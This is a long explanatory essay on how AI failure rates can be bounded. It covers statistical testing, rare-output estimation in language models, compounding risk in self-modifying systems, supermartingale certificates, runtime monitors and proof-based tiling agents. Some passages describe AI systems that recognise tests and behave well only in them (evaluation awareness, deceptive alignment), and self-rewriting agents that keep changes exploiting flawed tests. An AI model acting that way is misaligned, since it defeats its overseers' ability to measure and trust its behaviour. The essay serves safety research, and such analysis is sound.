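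They are also cautious about proofs, mainly because the formal model may not match reality. But a proof can justify a kind of belief that their calculation leaves out, namely that the failure rate is exactly zero. Suppose the engineer is 99.9% sure that her proof and its assumptions are right, in which case the system never fails. If they are wrong, it fails with some unknown probability q per trial. The chance that the argument is flawed, that the system nonetheless passes n trials, and that it fails on the next one is

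0.001 × q × (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

The expression is largest when q ≈ 1/n, where it comes to about 0.001 × 0.37/n. If q were much larger, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the flaw, and if it were much smaller, the next trial would probably go well anyway. After 1,000 clean trials, her probability of failure on the next trial is at most about 1 in 2.7 million, whatever q is. About 370,000 clean trials would bring it below one in a billion.

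So a proof can let us draw a much stronger conclusion from a feasible amount of testing. The 99.9% figure still has to be justified separately, and is probably too high for a large system. Experiments can't settle the choice between formal verification and redundant versions at this level of reliability, and Butler and Finelli conclude that it has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning other than experiment.

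Regulators have dealt with this awkwardly. Littlewood and Strigini report that the guidelines for software in civil airliners set no numerical limit on errors because no available method gave trustworthy figures, and instead called for good practice and documentation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

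### Test cases have to resemble real ones

All these calculations assume that the failure probability is the same in testing as in use. To ensure this, testers have to draw test cases from the same probability distribution as the cases the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

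Suppose an AI system fails on one type of request, which makes up one in a million test cases but one in a thousand real ones. It will probably pass 100,000 tests, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on its failure rate. The real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, more than thirty times higher, even though the testers made no statistical mistake. If the testers knew that no type of request was more than k times as common in use as in testing, they could bound the real failure rate at k × 3/n, where n is the number of tests passed.

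Even a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change a language model's chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. The rephrasings generally kept the meaning and were not attempts to trick the model being tested. When asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the language model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to the original wording. For the worst of the 25 rephrasings, the estimate was 19%.

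An ordinary user might happen on that wording, but an adversary would look for it. The average failure rate over a set of test questions is then the wrong quantity, because the adversary needs only one question that works and can repeat it. No finite k covers this. (Randomised smoothing, a technique for neural networks, gives a statistical bound that does hold against an adversary, but only one who makes small changes to an input.)

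The assumption also fails if the system can recognise tests, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in them. Suppose testers run 3 million trials, and the system recognises 99.9% of them as tests and behaves well in those, whatever it would do in use. Only the other 3,000 show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the bound on its failure rate in use rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this, since the testers don't know which ones the system recognised.

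*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses an extreme version called deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. The paper suggests estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible real situation some probability. This requires a much weaker sampling assumption, but dangerous inputs might be so rare in that distribution that random sampling would never find one.

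### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a language model produce a particular output. They used three very small models. Each input was a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn independently at random, and the output was the single token that the model rated most likely. They found the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, in which direct sampling would usually find no examples of the chosen output.

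One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution q that favours inputs likely to cause the rare output, rather than from the real distribution p. It corrects for this by counting each success as p(x)/q(x), where x is the input. If an input has a real probability of one in a billion but q produces it one time in a thousand, a success on that input counts as a millionth of a success. The average is correct in the long run for any q that can produce all the relevant inputs, but a poor choice of q makes it vary widely from run to run.

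Another method estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for inputs that produce it. It records the model's internal state just before the output for many random inputs, and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 observed states into over 4 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would give the rare output. The method assumes that a and b are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

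Importance sampling was more accurate than the second approach, and both were more accurate than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the outputs as random makes it easy to estimate how often a random input will produce that hash.

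A later test on the same data makes these results look weaker. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true frequencies, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no successful input and returned an estimate of zero, which is a dangerous error because it looks like evidence of safety. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

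Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It defines levels that measure how close an internal state comes to producing the output. If there are eight levels, and the chance of reaching each from the one before is 1 in 10, the chance of reaching the last is 1 in 100 million, yet no single step is hard to estimate. The method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from one output to another. Recombination did better on measures that penalise underestimates heavily, so an auditor worried about catastrophes might prefer it.

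The results above concern single tokens from tiny models. Angell and colleagues studied complete answers from larger chat models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal states to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

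They could check this only where 10,000 direct samples contained at least one harmful answer, so only for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 or more. They also report estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which nobody has checked. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, so any harm it overlooked is missing from both sets of figures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

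### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer may care less about the average request than about the worst one among billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad it will be from a much smaller sample. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the largest values follow

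−ln Q(n) = C × n<sup>−k</sup>

where C and k are constants, which they fit to the ten worst test queries. As an invented example, suppose −ln Q(n) is 10 for n = 100 and 8 for n = 1,000. The worst query in a hundred then elicits the behaviour about once in 22,000 tries, and the worst in a thousand about once in 3,000. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by 0.8, so for n = 100,000 it is about 5.1. The worst query in 100,000 should elicit the behaviour about once in 170 tries, although nobody has seen that query.

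Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of harmful answers in general.

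This is impressive for a method that extrapolates a hundredfold from ten data points. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that adversaries do not adapt to the model's answers. They never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive, but they think their method would extend to that scale. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that there is little reason to believe a statistical model that is accurate at moderate reliability stays accurate at extreme reliability. Their objection applies here, and also to the estimates of a few in a trillion.

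### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system passes a million tests without a failure. If the tests were independent and resembled real use, a failure rate above 3 in a million would have produced this result less than 5% of the time. Even a rate of 3 in a million would mean about 3,000 failures over a billion uses. The result also doesn't justify 95% credence that the rate is this low, because the tests may have been unrepresentative, the system may have recognised them, or the judge may have missed some failures.

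Test results also apply only to the version of the program that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They think testing can give confidence in the repair only if the program is run again for a long time. The same problem arises when a language model is retrained, and each time a system modifies itself.

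## When do small failure probabilities add up over many steps?

An AI system that rewrites itself might do so a great many times, and every rewrite is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose that each rewrite causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that n rewrites in a row go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

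1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

When p is small, this is close to 1 − e<sup>−np</sup>. A thousand rewrites that each carry a one-in-a-billion risk have a combined risk of about one in a million, or n times p. But a billion such rewrites have a combined risk of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. To keep the combined risk below 1%, each rewrite would have to be about a hundred times safer. By the rule of three, each new version would need 300 billion trials without a failure to establish that.

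The result depends heavily on the rewrites failing independently. If a single hidden fault instead makes either every rewrite catastrophic or none, the combined risk is p, however many rewrites there are.

### Ten steps or ten thousand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, argued that proofs could keep risks from compounding. MIRI quotes a September 2005 mailing-list message in which he discussed proofs that a processor's design is correct. No known algorithm could find such a proof unaided within the age of the universe, but a machine can check one if people choose the intermediate results. Yudkowsky claimed that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He did not claim that formal proofs are certain, since the axioms might contradict each other.

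A valid rule of inference never leads from true statements to a false one. If the axioms are true, every line derived from them by valid rules is also true, so a longer proof has no greater chance of reaching a false conclusion.

The argument needs axioms that are true, not just consistent. The valve engineer's axioms don't contradict each other, but if a valve sticks, one of them is false, and so are some of its consequences. Yudkowsky put the requirement this way in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that announced a draft paper by him and Marcello Herreshoff.

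The post applies the argument to a series of self-modifications. Suppose an AI system proves that each rewrite is safe before making it, and every proof starts from the same axioms. One could join a billion of these proofs into one long proof, so if the axioms are true, all the rewrites are safe. Yudkowsky wrote that the steps have no significant "conditionally independent" chance of failure, meaning that further steps add no further risk if the axioms are true.

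For example, suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the axioms are false. The risk from this source is at most one in a thousand, whether the system rewrites itself once or a billion times. Unproved rewrites that each carried an independent one-in-a-billion risk would be safer up to about a million rewrites, and increasingly dangerous by comparison after that. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that rewrites itself very many times.

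Yudkowsky had particular changes in mind, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals. He thought average performance on a set of test problems was the wrong standard for changes that could be catastrophic. He also expected self-modification to take place, at least at first, inside a computer chip, which behaves very predictably. It is easier to write true axioms about a chip than about a chemical plant, and he agreed that logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer.

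The argument covers only errors of inference. If an axiom is false or the specification omits something important, every rewrite can fail for the same reason. For example, an AI system might rewrite the valve controller a billion times and prove each time that the new version never opens both valves at once. Any of those versions might still let the tank overflow, and the billion proofs are no evidence that they won't.

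The axioms also have to stay the same. If each rewrite relies on a new assumption, perhaps about a new chip or type of valve, and each assumption has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could again reach 63% after a billion rewrites.

The argument also doesn't apply to proofs that people write and check by hand. If a mathematician makes a slip in one step out of a thousand, about 99% of her ten-step proofs will be free of slips, but only about one in 22,000 of her ten-thousand-step proofs. A proof checker removes this problem but leaves the risk of a bug in the checker. A longer proof is a little more likely to run into such a bug, but the total risk can't exceed the chance that the bug exists.

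### What if the risks keep falling?

In a comment on the post, Jonah Sinick questioned whether every step had to be almost free of risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 at the first step, 0.001 at the second, 0.0001 at the third and so on, the total chance stays below 2% even if the steps never end.

The arithmetic is right (the total is about 1.1%), but there is a chance of never having a catastrophe only if the risks fall quickly enough for their sum over all steps to be finite. If the risk at step k is 1/(100k), for example, it starts at 1% and drops to one in 100 billion by the billionth step. The chance of at least one catastrophe by then is still about 19%, and it approaches certainty as the steps continue.

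Another commenter asked why independent risks should fall. They might if people or less advanced AIs solved the system's problems for it over a long period, but the commenter found both the help and the timescale implausible. The commenter also thought it absurd that anyone could know enough about them to assign such probabilities. Sinick replied that the Chinese economy stagnated for a long time but later grew fairly reliably, and that he expected AI to become more stable in a similar way.

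An AI system that gets better at checking its own work may well make fewer mistakes, but its rewrites may also become more complicated. A clean record doesn't justify Sinick's pattern either. After k steps without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini's initially ignorant observer would put the risk at the next step at about 1/k, which falls too slowly for the sum of the risks to be finite. In Sinick's pattern, the risk at the tenth step is already one in 100 billion, far too small to confirm by testing. The pattern therefore needs some other justification, and the analogy with China provides only weak support.

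### A score that never falls in expectation

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, doubted that an AI system would need to prove that its self-modifications were safe, or that it could. He proposed using martingales instead. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. In a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the present one, as when the game favours the casino. Steinhardt suggested that if every step towards failure is balanced, in probability, by a step away from it, the total risk can stay low for an extremely long time even though every step is uncertain.

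Wei Dai asked which quantity was supposed to behave like this. Benja Fallenstein offered an illustration, a civilisation that wants to survive for ever and controls some share of the universe's resources. For an AI system, the share would become a score X for its quality, between 0 and 1, where 0 means a permanent catastrophe. Suppose that the score never falls in expectation, so that at each step its expected next value is at least its present value. Its expected value at any later time t is then at least today's score, X<sub>0</sub>. But the score at time t is 0 if the catastrophe has happened and at most 1 if it hasn't, so its expected value can't exceed the probability that it hasn't. Therefore

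P(no catastrophe by time t) ≥ E[X<sub>t</sub>] ≥ X<sub>0</sub>

where E means "expected value". Today's score does not depend on t, and a catastrophe is permanent, so the chance that it never happens is also at least X<sub>0</sub>.

For example, suppose the score starts at 0.99 and moves up or down by 0.01 at each step, with equal probability, until it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. The chance that it ever reaches 0 is exactly 1%, although each step is as unpredictable as a coin toss. (Steinhardt pointed out that a score like this is technically a submartingale. Counting failure as 1 and success as 0 makes it a supermartingale.)

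Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the problem. We wanted a good chance that no failure ever happens, and the condition on the score describes that situation without giving a way to achieve it.

The arithmetic supports this objection. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-billion risk, no such score could exist, because the average score of the surviving systems would have to keep rising to offset the risk. Starting from 0.99, it would have to pass 1 after about ten million rewrites, which is impossible. So showing that a score meets the condition also shows that the risks do not compound.

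Steinhardt replied that a restatement can be important because it suggests methods. An AI system might accept a risk only when it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks. One could define a single function that combines the risk to humanity with what the system knows about the world and about what people want, and forbid any action that is expected to make the function's value worse. That expectation would rest on probabilities that we have reason to think are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time.

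Yudkowsky could imagine proving how a successor's algorithms work, but he did not see how to begin with a martingale, or where its basic statistical guarantees would come from. He thought testing could provide those guarantees only if the test cases were independent and came from the same distribution as the real cases, since otherwise every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt replied that some statistical tests do not require that assumption.

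Steinhardt was right about the tests, but Yudkowsky's question about where the guarantees come from still needs an answer, because the condition on the score has to hold almost exactly. If the expected score can fall by up to η at each step, the lower bound on the chance of surviving n steps drops from X<sub>0</sub> to X<sub>0</sub> − nη. With a starting score of 0.99 and η of one in a billion, the bound falls to zero within a billion steps. Testing could hardly establish a value of η much smaller than that, so the original problem returns. A proof could establish that η is exactly zero, but only within a world model.

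### Certificates for learned controllers

Engineers who design control systems combine the two ideas by proving, from a world model with random disturbances, that some function of the system's state is a supermartingale. They call this function a supermartingale certificate. Steinhardt knew this field, since *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2012 paper by him and Russ Tedrake on verifying noisy systems over a finite time.

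Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use certificates for systems that have to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. Their function V is never negative. It is at most 1 wherever the system might start, at least β wherever it is unsafe, and it falls in expectation everywhere else until the system reaches the goal. Then

P(the system reaches the goal safely) ≥ 1 − 1/β

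To see why, let q be the chance that the system enters the unsafe region before reaching the goal. When the system first does either, the expected value of V is at least qβ. V starts at 1 or below and its expected value falls from there, so qβ is at most 1 and q is at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system reaches the goal without entering the unsafe region at least 95% of the time.

Kong and colleagues train a neural network to represent V. The conditions must hold at all of the infinitely many states, so checking examples is not enough. Their program divides the possible states into small cells and calculates upper and lower bounds on the relevant quantities in each cell. It keeps training the network and splitting the cells where the conditions might fail, until the worst case allowed by the bounds meets the conditions in every cell.

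The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, which are the quantities needed to describe the state. A simple pendulum has two, its angle and its speed. On a standard test system that can have any number of dimensions, the method needed the following resources to certify a 95% chance of success.

| Dimensions | Cells | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
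| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

This was an advance. A method that Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina published in 2025 ran out of memory in three dimensions.

The system's behaviour was already fixed in these tests, but Kong and colleagues also trained a neural controller and its certificate together for each of four systems with two or three dimensions. The most realistic system was a model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to move from near-hovering to forward flight despite random disturbances. Training took about 23 hours and produced a controller with a certified success rate of at least 95%, which succeeded in every simulation.

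For ten dimensions, the method used random sampling instead. With a million sampled states, it took about a minute and a half and gave near-total confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except in a region containing at most about 0.013% of the states, as weighted by the sampling. This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because the bound on the chance of success requires the conditions to hold in that region too, and even a tiny region can lie on the path the system usually takes.

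*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a different sampling method, which runs the learned controller from many starting points and records whether each run stays safe. The result has two error terms, one for how often the system may become unsafe and one for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative.

The theorems behind certificates can also be wrong. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* cites a 2023 paper in which So, Clark and Fan argued that the probability-one safety guarantees claimed for a particular kind of certificate "do not hold".

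In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning could supply a suitable score for a more complicated system. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and its value function estimates how much reward it will collect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If the reward comes from reaching the states we want, the value rises in expectation as the system approaches them, so a constant minus the value falls. Abate and colleagues prove that, under certain further conditions, the value function of a system that is sure to meet its specification encodes a certificate. Someone would still have to check a value function learned in practice. Their experiments used only a small grid world, where they could calculate the values directly.

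Even five dimensions is very few for a system that rewrites itself, because its state would include its own program and anything in its surroundings that might affect it.

### When the world departs from the model

A certificate does not resolve Yudkowsky's worry about context either, because its proof assumes a fixed world model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the system in use and raising an alarm when there is enough evidence that the certificate no longer holds.

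One of their examples is a robot that moves towards a target in small steps. It moves forward three quarters of the time and slips back by the same distance the other quarter. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which falls in expectation. A single slip proves nothing, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence, which it does through imaginary betting. It starts with one unit of money and at each step stakes some of it on the robot slipping. If it always stakes half its money, then under their scoring a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875.

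While the robot slips a quarter of the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, someone who starts with one unit, makes only fair or unfavourable bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. So if the alarm sounds at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If the robot starts slipping three quarters of the time on a steep slope, the money will typically pass 100 after about 22 steps.

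The observations don't have to be independent or come from an unchanging distribution, which supports Steinhardt's reply. Giacobbe and colleagues report that their monitors effectively detected changes in how benchmark systems behaved. But the theorem limits only false alarms and doesn't guarantee that the monitor will notice a real change in time. If a change caused a catastrophe within a step or two, the monitor could collect almost no evidence beforehand.

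## Why study agents that act only on what they can prove?

Proofs can stop risks from building up over a billion rewrites only if the AI system making the rewrites can find the proofs. To see what this would involve, researchers have described idealised agents that act only on what they can prove.

### The Gödel machine

This line of work begins with the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. While the machine works on a task, a part of it called the proof searcher looks for improvements to the machine's own code. Each change is permanent, and the machine makes it only when the searcher has found a formal proof that the change will increase expected utility, meaning the average reward the machine will collect, weighted by probability.

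*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, points out that his theory takes two difficulties into account. The machine has only one life, so it can't try a change, reset the world and try another. Searching for proofs also takes time that the machine could have used to collect reward.

Nobody had found a practical way to build an agent that acts only on what it can prove. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), feasible versions became possible only with agents based on large language models, and the best-known of those do not use proofs.

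Yudkowsky made a more basic complaint in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he called Schmidhuber's criterion for switching to new code underspecified. An agent with limited computing power can't keep searching until it finds the best possible rewrite. If it accepts any rewrite that meets a fixed standard, it may end up with a poor one. Requiring a provable improvement is stricter than that, but many rewrites could qualify, and some would be much better than others.

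### Two registers

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) starts with a simpler agent in a known, deterministic world. The agent has a complete and correct model of this world, in which each action has exactly one outcome. It may still not know the outcome, because working it out can take a lot of reasoning.

For example, suppose the agent can write numbers into two registers (storage locations in a computer). Its goal, G, is for the two numbers to have a sum of 8 and a product of 12. If the agent does nothing, the default outcome is harmless. Writing the wrong numbers is far worse than doing nothing.

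These costs are the reason for demanding proof. Suppose that success is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and a wrong setting costs a million. (These figures are invented.) An agent with credence c that its numbers are right should write them only if

c − 1,000,000 × (1 − c) > 0

This requires the chance of a mistake to be below about one in a million. A proof-based agent takes an action only after proving that the action will lead to G or leave the default outcome in place, without calculating such probabilities. A simple version could work as follows.

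1. Take the next action on a list of possible actions, with "do nothing" at the end.
2. Look for a formal proof, up to some time limit, that this action leads to G or leaves the default.
3. If a proof checker accepts such a proof, which may come from any source, take the action and stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

For example, the agent might consider writing 3 and 5. Their sum is 8 but their product is 15, so no proof exists unless the agent's axioms are false. It then tries 2 and 6. The world model implies that the registers will hold whatever the agent writes, and arithmetic gives 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. This completes the proof, so the agent writes the numbers. If the time limit had been too short, it would have done nothing, which would have missed the goal but caused no harm.

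### Approving a successor without predicting its moves

The agent could also start a second program and let that program set the registers. Starting it is an action like any other, so the agent needs a proof about what will happen if it does. If the agent could get that proof by predicting exactly which numbers the second program will write, it could write them itself and would not need the second program.

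*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so they can't have known the moves in advance, but they knew that Deep Blue would try to win. *Vingean reflection* adds that they concluded this by reasoning about how the machine searched through possible continuations of a game, without needing to picture its actual moves or Kasparov's replies.

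Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that an agent has to approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. The rule, also called the Vingean principle, is named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

A reader of that article objected that one could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pen and paper, and so predict its moves exactly. This is true in principle, but doing so would amount to running Deep Blue very slowly. It would also give the moves for only one game, but the programmers had to decide whether to build the machine before they knew what any opponent would play.

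In the theory of tiling agents, the principle becomes a restriction on the form of the proof. The builder can't rely on a statement such as "the successor will write 2 and 6". It has to prove a statement about all the successor's possible actions at once:

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b leads to G or leaves the default

Logicians call the phrase "for every action b" a quantifier. Arbital states the restriction as a rule that the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers.

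This can be easy with the registers. Suppose the last lines of the second program check whether the two numbers it has chosen add up to 8 and multiply to 12, write the numbers if they do, and otherwise write nothing. The builder can prove the general statement from those lines alone, without knowing how the program chooses its numbers or whether it will choose 2 and 6 or 6 and 2.

A successor that does more interesting things can't finish with such a simple test. It might instead be another proof-based agent with a better way to search for proofs. The builder would like to argue that the successor acts only on what it has proved, that what it has proved is true, and that its actions are therefore safe. But if both agents use the same axioms, the Löbian obstacle prevents the builder from proving that whatever the successor proves is true.

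### What the authors wanted from the model

Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to describing a machine that uses unlimited computing power to play perfect chess, by following every possible game to its end and working backwards to find the best move. No real computer can do this, and knowing the method is far from enough to build Deep Blue. But he thought that anyone who couldn't describe even the unlimited machine must be confused about chess and would have no hope of building a limited one. He admitted he couldn't be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI.

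He also did not claim that AI systems will be theorem provers, or that the results of Gödel and Löb will prevent anyone from building them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he explained that the paper uses logic because logicians already have good tools for describing systems that reason about themselves. He accepted that anyone who builds a safe self-modifying AI will have got past the Löbian obstacle somehow, perhaps as a side effect of other work.

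The aim was to make one difficulty precise enough that people could tell whether a proposed solution worked. The paper spends its first four chapters on that difficulty. It then uses the same concepts to state two harder problems, one about agents that reason with probabilities and one about agents with limited computing power, but it doesn't even partly solve either.

Yudkowsky pointed to AIXI as a precedent. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which would need infinite computing power. He thought it had been useful mainly because it helped critics state their objections exactly. For example, they could point out that AIXI can have preferences only about its own sensory inputs, not about the world that causes them. He said he would count his own paper as a success if somebody listed five important properties its agents lack.

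### Test scores in place of proofs

By dropping the demand for proof, other researchers have built programs that rewrite themselves. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, has them modify their own code to produce new agents, and tests the new agents on programming problems. It keeps an archive rather than a single best agent because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants.

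The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its older agents in an archive, so a bad rewrite wastes only some computing time and one branch of the archive. This removes one of the conditions that made Schmidhuber's problem hard. In the original Gödel machine, a bad rewrite could be permanent, so each rewrite had to be right before the machine made it.

Wang and colleagues developed a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, after finding that an agent's test score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. Two earlier systems had chosen which agents to modify using measures based on the agents' own performance. Those measures had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with how well the agents' descendants eventually did, where 1 would be a perfect match.

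Their own method pools an agent's test results with those of its descendants and scores the agent by the share of tests passed. For example, suppose agent A has passed 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants have passed 20 of 90, while agent B has passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 50 of 90. A did better on its own tests, but the method favours B, whose pooled score is 54% compared with 26% for A. This measure had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with later success on two sets of problems.

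The improvement in final results was smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.67%. Of the best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and another system, SICA, one solved 50% and the other 53.33%. SICA kept hitting errors after using 45% of its computing budget. The percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 30, so the comparison probably used only a small part of the 500 in the collection, and gaps of one or two problems in 30 could easily be luck. On a related collection, an agent developed by the Huxley-Gödel Machine matched the best officially checked results of coding agents designed by people.

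Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects their system with Schmidhuber's. If the system had an exact value for how good the best agent in each line would eventually be, instead of an estimate, it could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. But they assume that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, that finding proofs uses no resources, and that every rewrite uses one unit of a fixed budget. These assumptions are reasonable for developing a coding agent in a test environment that resets after each trial, but they exclude the case that worried Yudkowsky, in which a single bad rewrite is a catastrophe.

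A system that selects agents by their scores will also tend to keep a rewrite that raises the score by exploiting a badly designed test. Requiring proof would not solve this by itself. If the designers of a Gödel machine mistakenly defined utility as the test score, the machine could correctly prove that exploiting the test increases utility, and would then rewrite itself to do so.

These systems also leave part of themselves unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it maintains its archive or chooses agents to modify, although *Darwin Godel Machine* mentions this as a possible extension. More recent systems can change more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that Gödel Agent does this by changing its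 program while it is running. When a system can change more of itself, less of the procedure for checking those changes stays fixed.

### Is the model too far from real AI?

Sinick, who had questioned whether every rewrite must be nearly free of risk, also doubted that the paper's model would ever be relevant. He argued that one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own rules for evaluating positions. If there are ten billion equally plausible models, he reasoned, research on any one of them will almost certainly be wasted. He thought it better to wait until people knew what advanced AI would look like, and meanwhile to help capable, well-intentioned people gain influence.

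Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on how an economy could build another economy that kept the same underlying prices. Such a paper would approach the same question from a different angle, and its failures would be informative too. This is a good defence of starting somewhere, but it doesn't address Sinick's point about what else the researchers could have done with their time.

Another commenter in that discussion gave a better reason to expect the question to remain important even if the model is abandoned. This view focuses on whether an agent can reason about how it will change. A capable agent should be able to seek out information because it understands that the information will improve its later decisions, not only because it was built to value information. To plan this way, an agent needs some justified trust in its future reasoning, even if it never edits its code.

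A longer argument followed *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time. He asked why academics had taken so long to discover certain ideas. One of his examples was a 2013 result by Paul Christiano about systems that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. Steinhardt found the result interesting but thought MIRI had oversold it. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance.

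Steinhardt's main objection was that people predict their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason why AI systems should be different. He also pointed out that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can settle such questions for every program. He suspected the obstacle looked important only because MIRI had not tried its ideas on concrete examples.

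Christiano answered that nobody had a formal account of the reasoning "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people reason like this successfully, we don't yet understand something about it. Another commenter questioned how successful they are, since people often fail to predict how they will behave in a different mood, even though they don't have to allow for radical changes to their own minds.

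Fallenstein then asked Steinhardt to imagine being a computer emulation of his own brain, trying to become superintelligent through billions of small modifications without losing his values. Fallenstein argued that if Steinhardt relied on careful but ordinary human reasoning, he would either make a disastrous mistake or give up most of the changes because he couldn't be confident enough in them. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the necessary confidence. The argument assumes that the risks of the separate changes accumulate.

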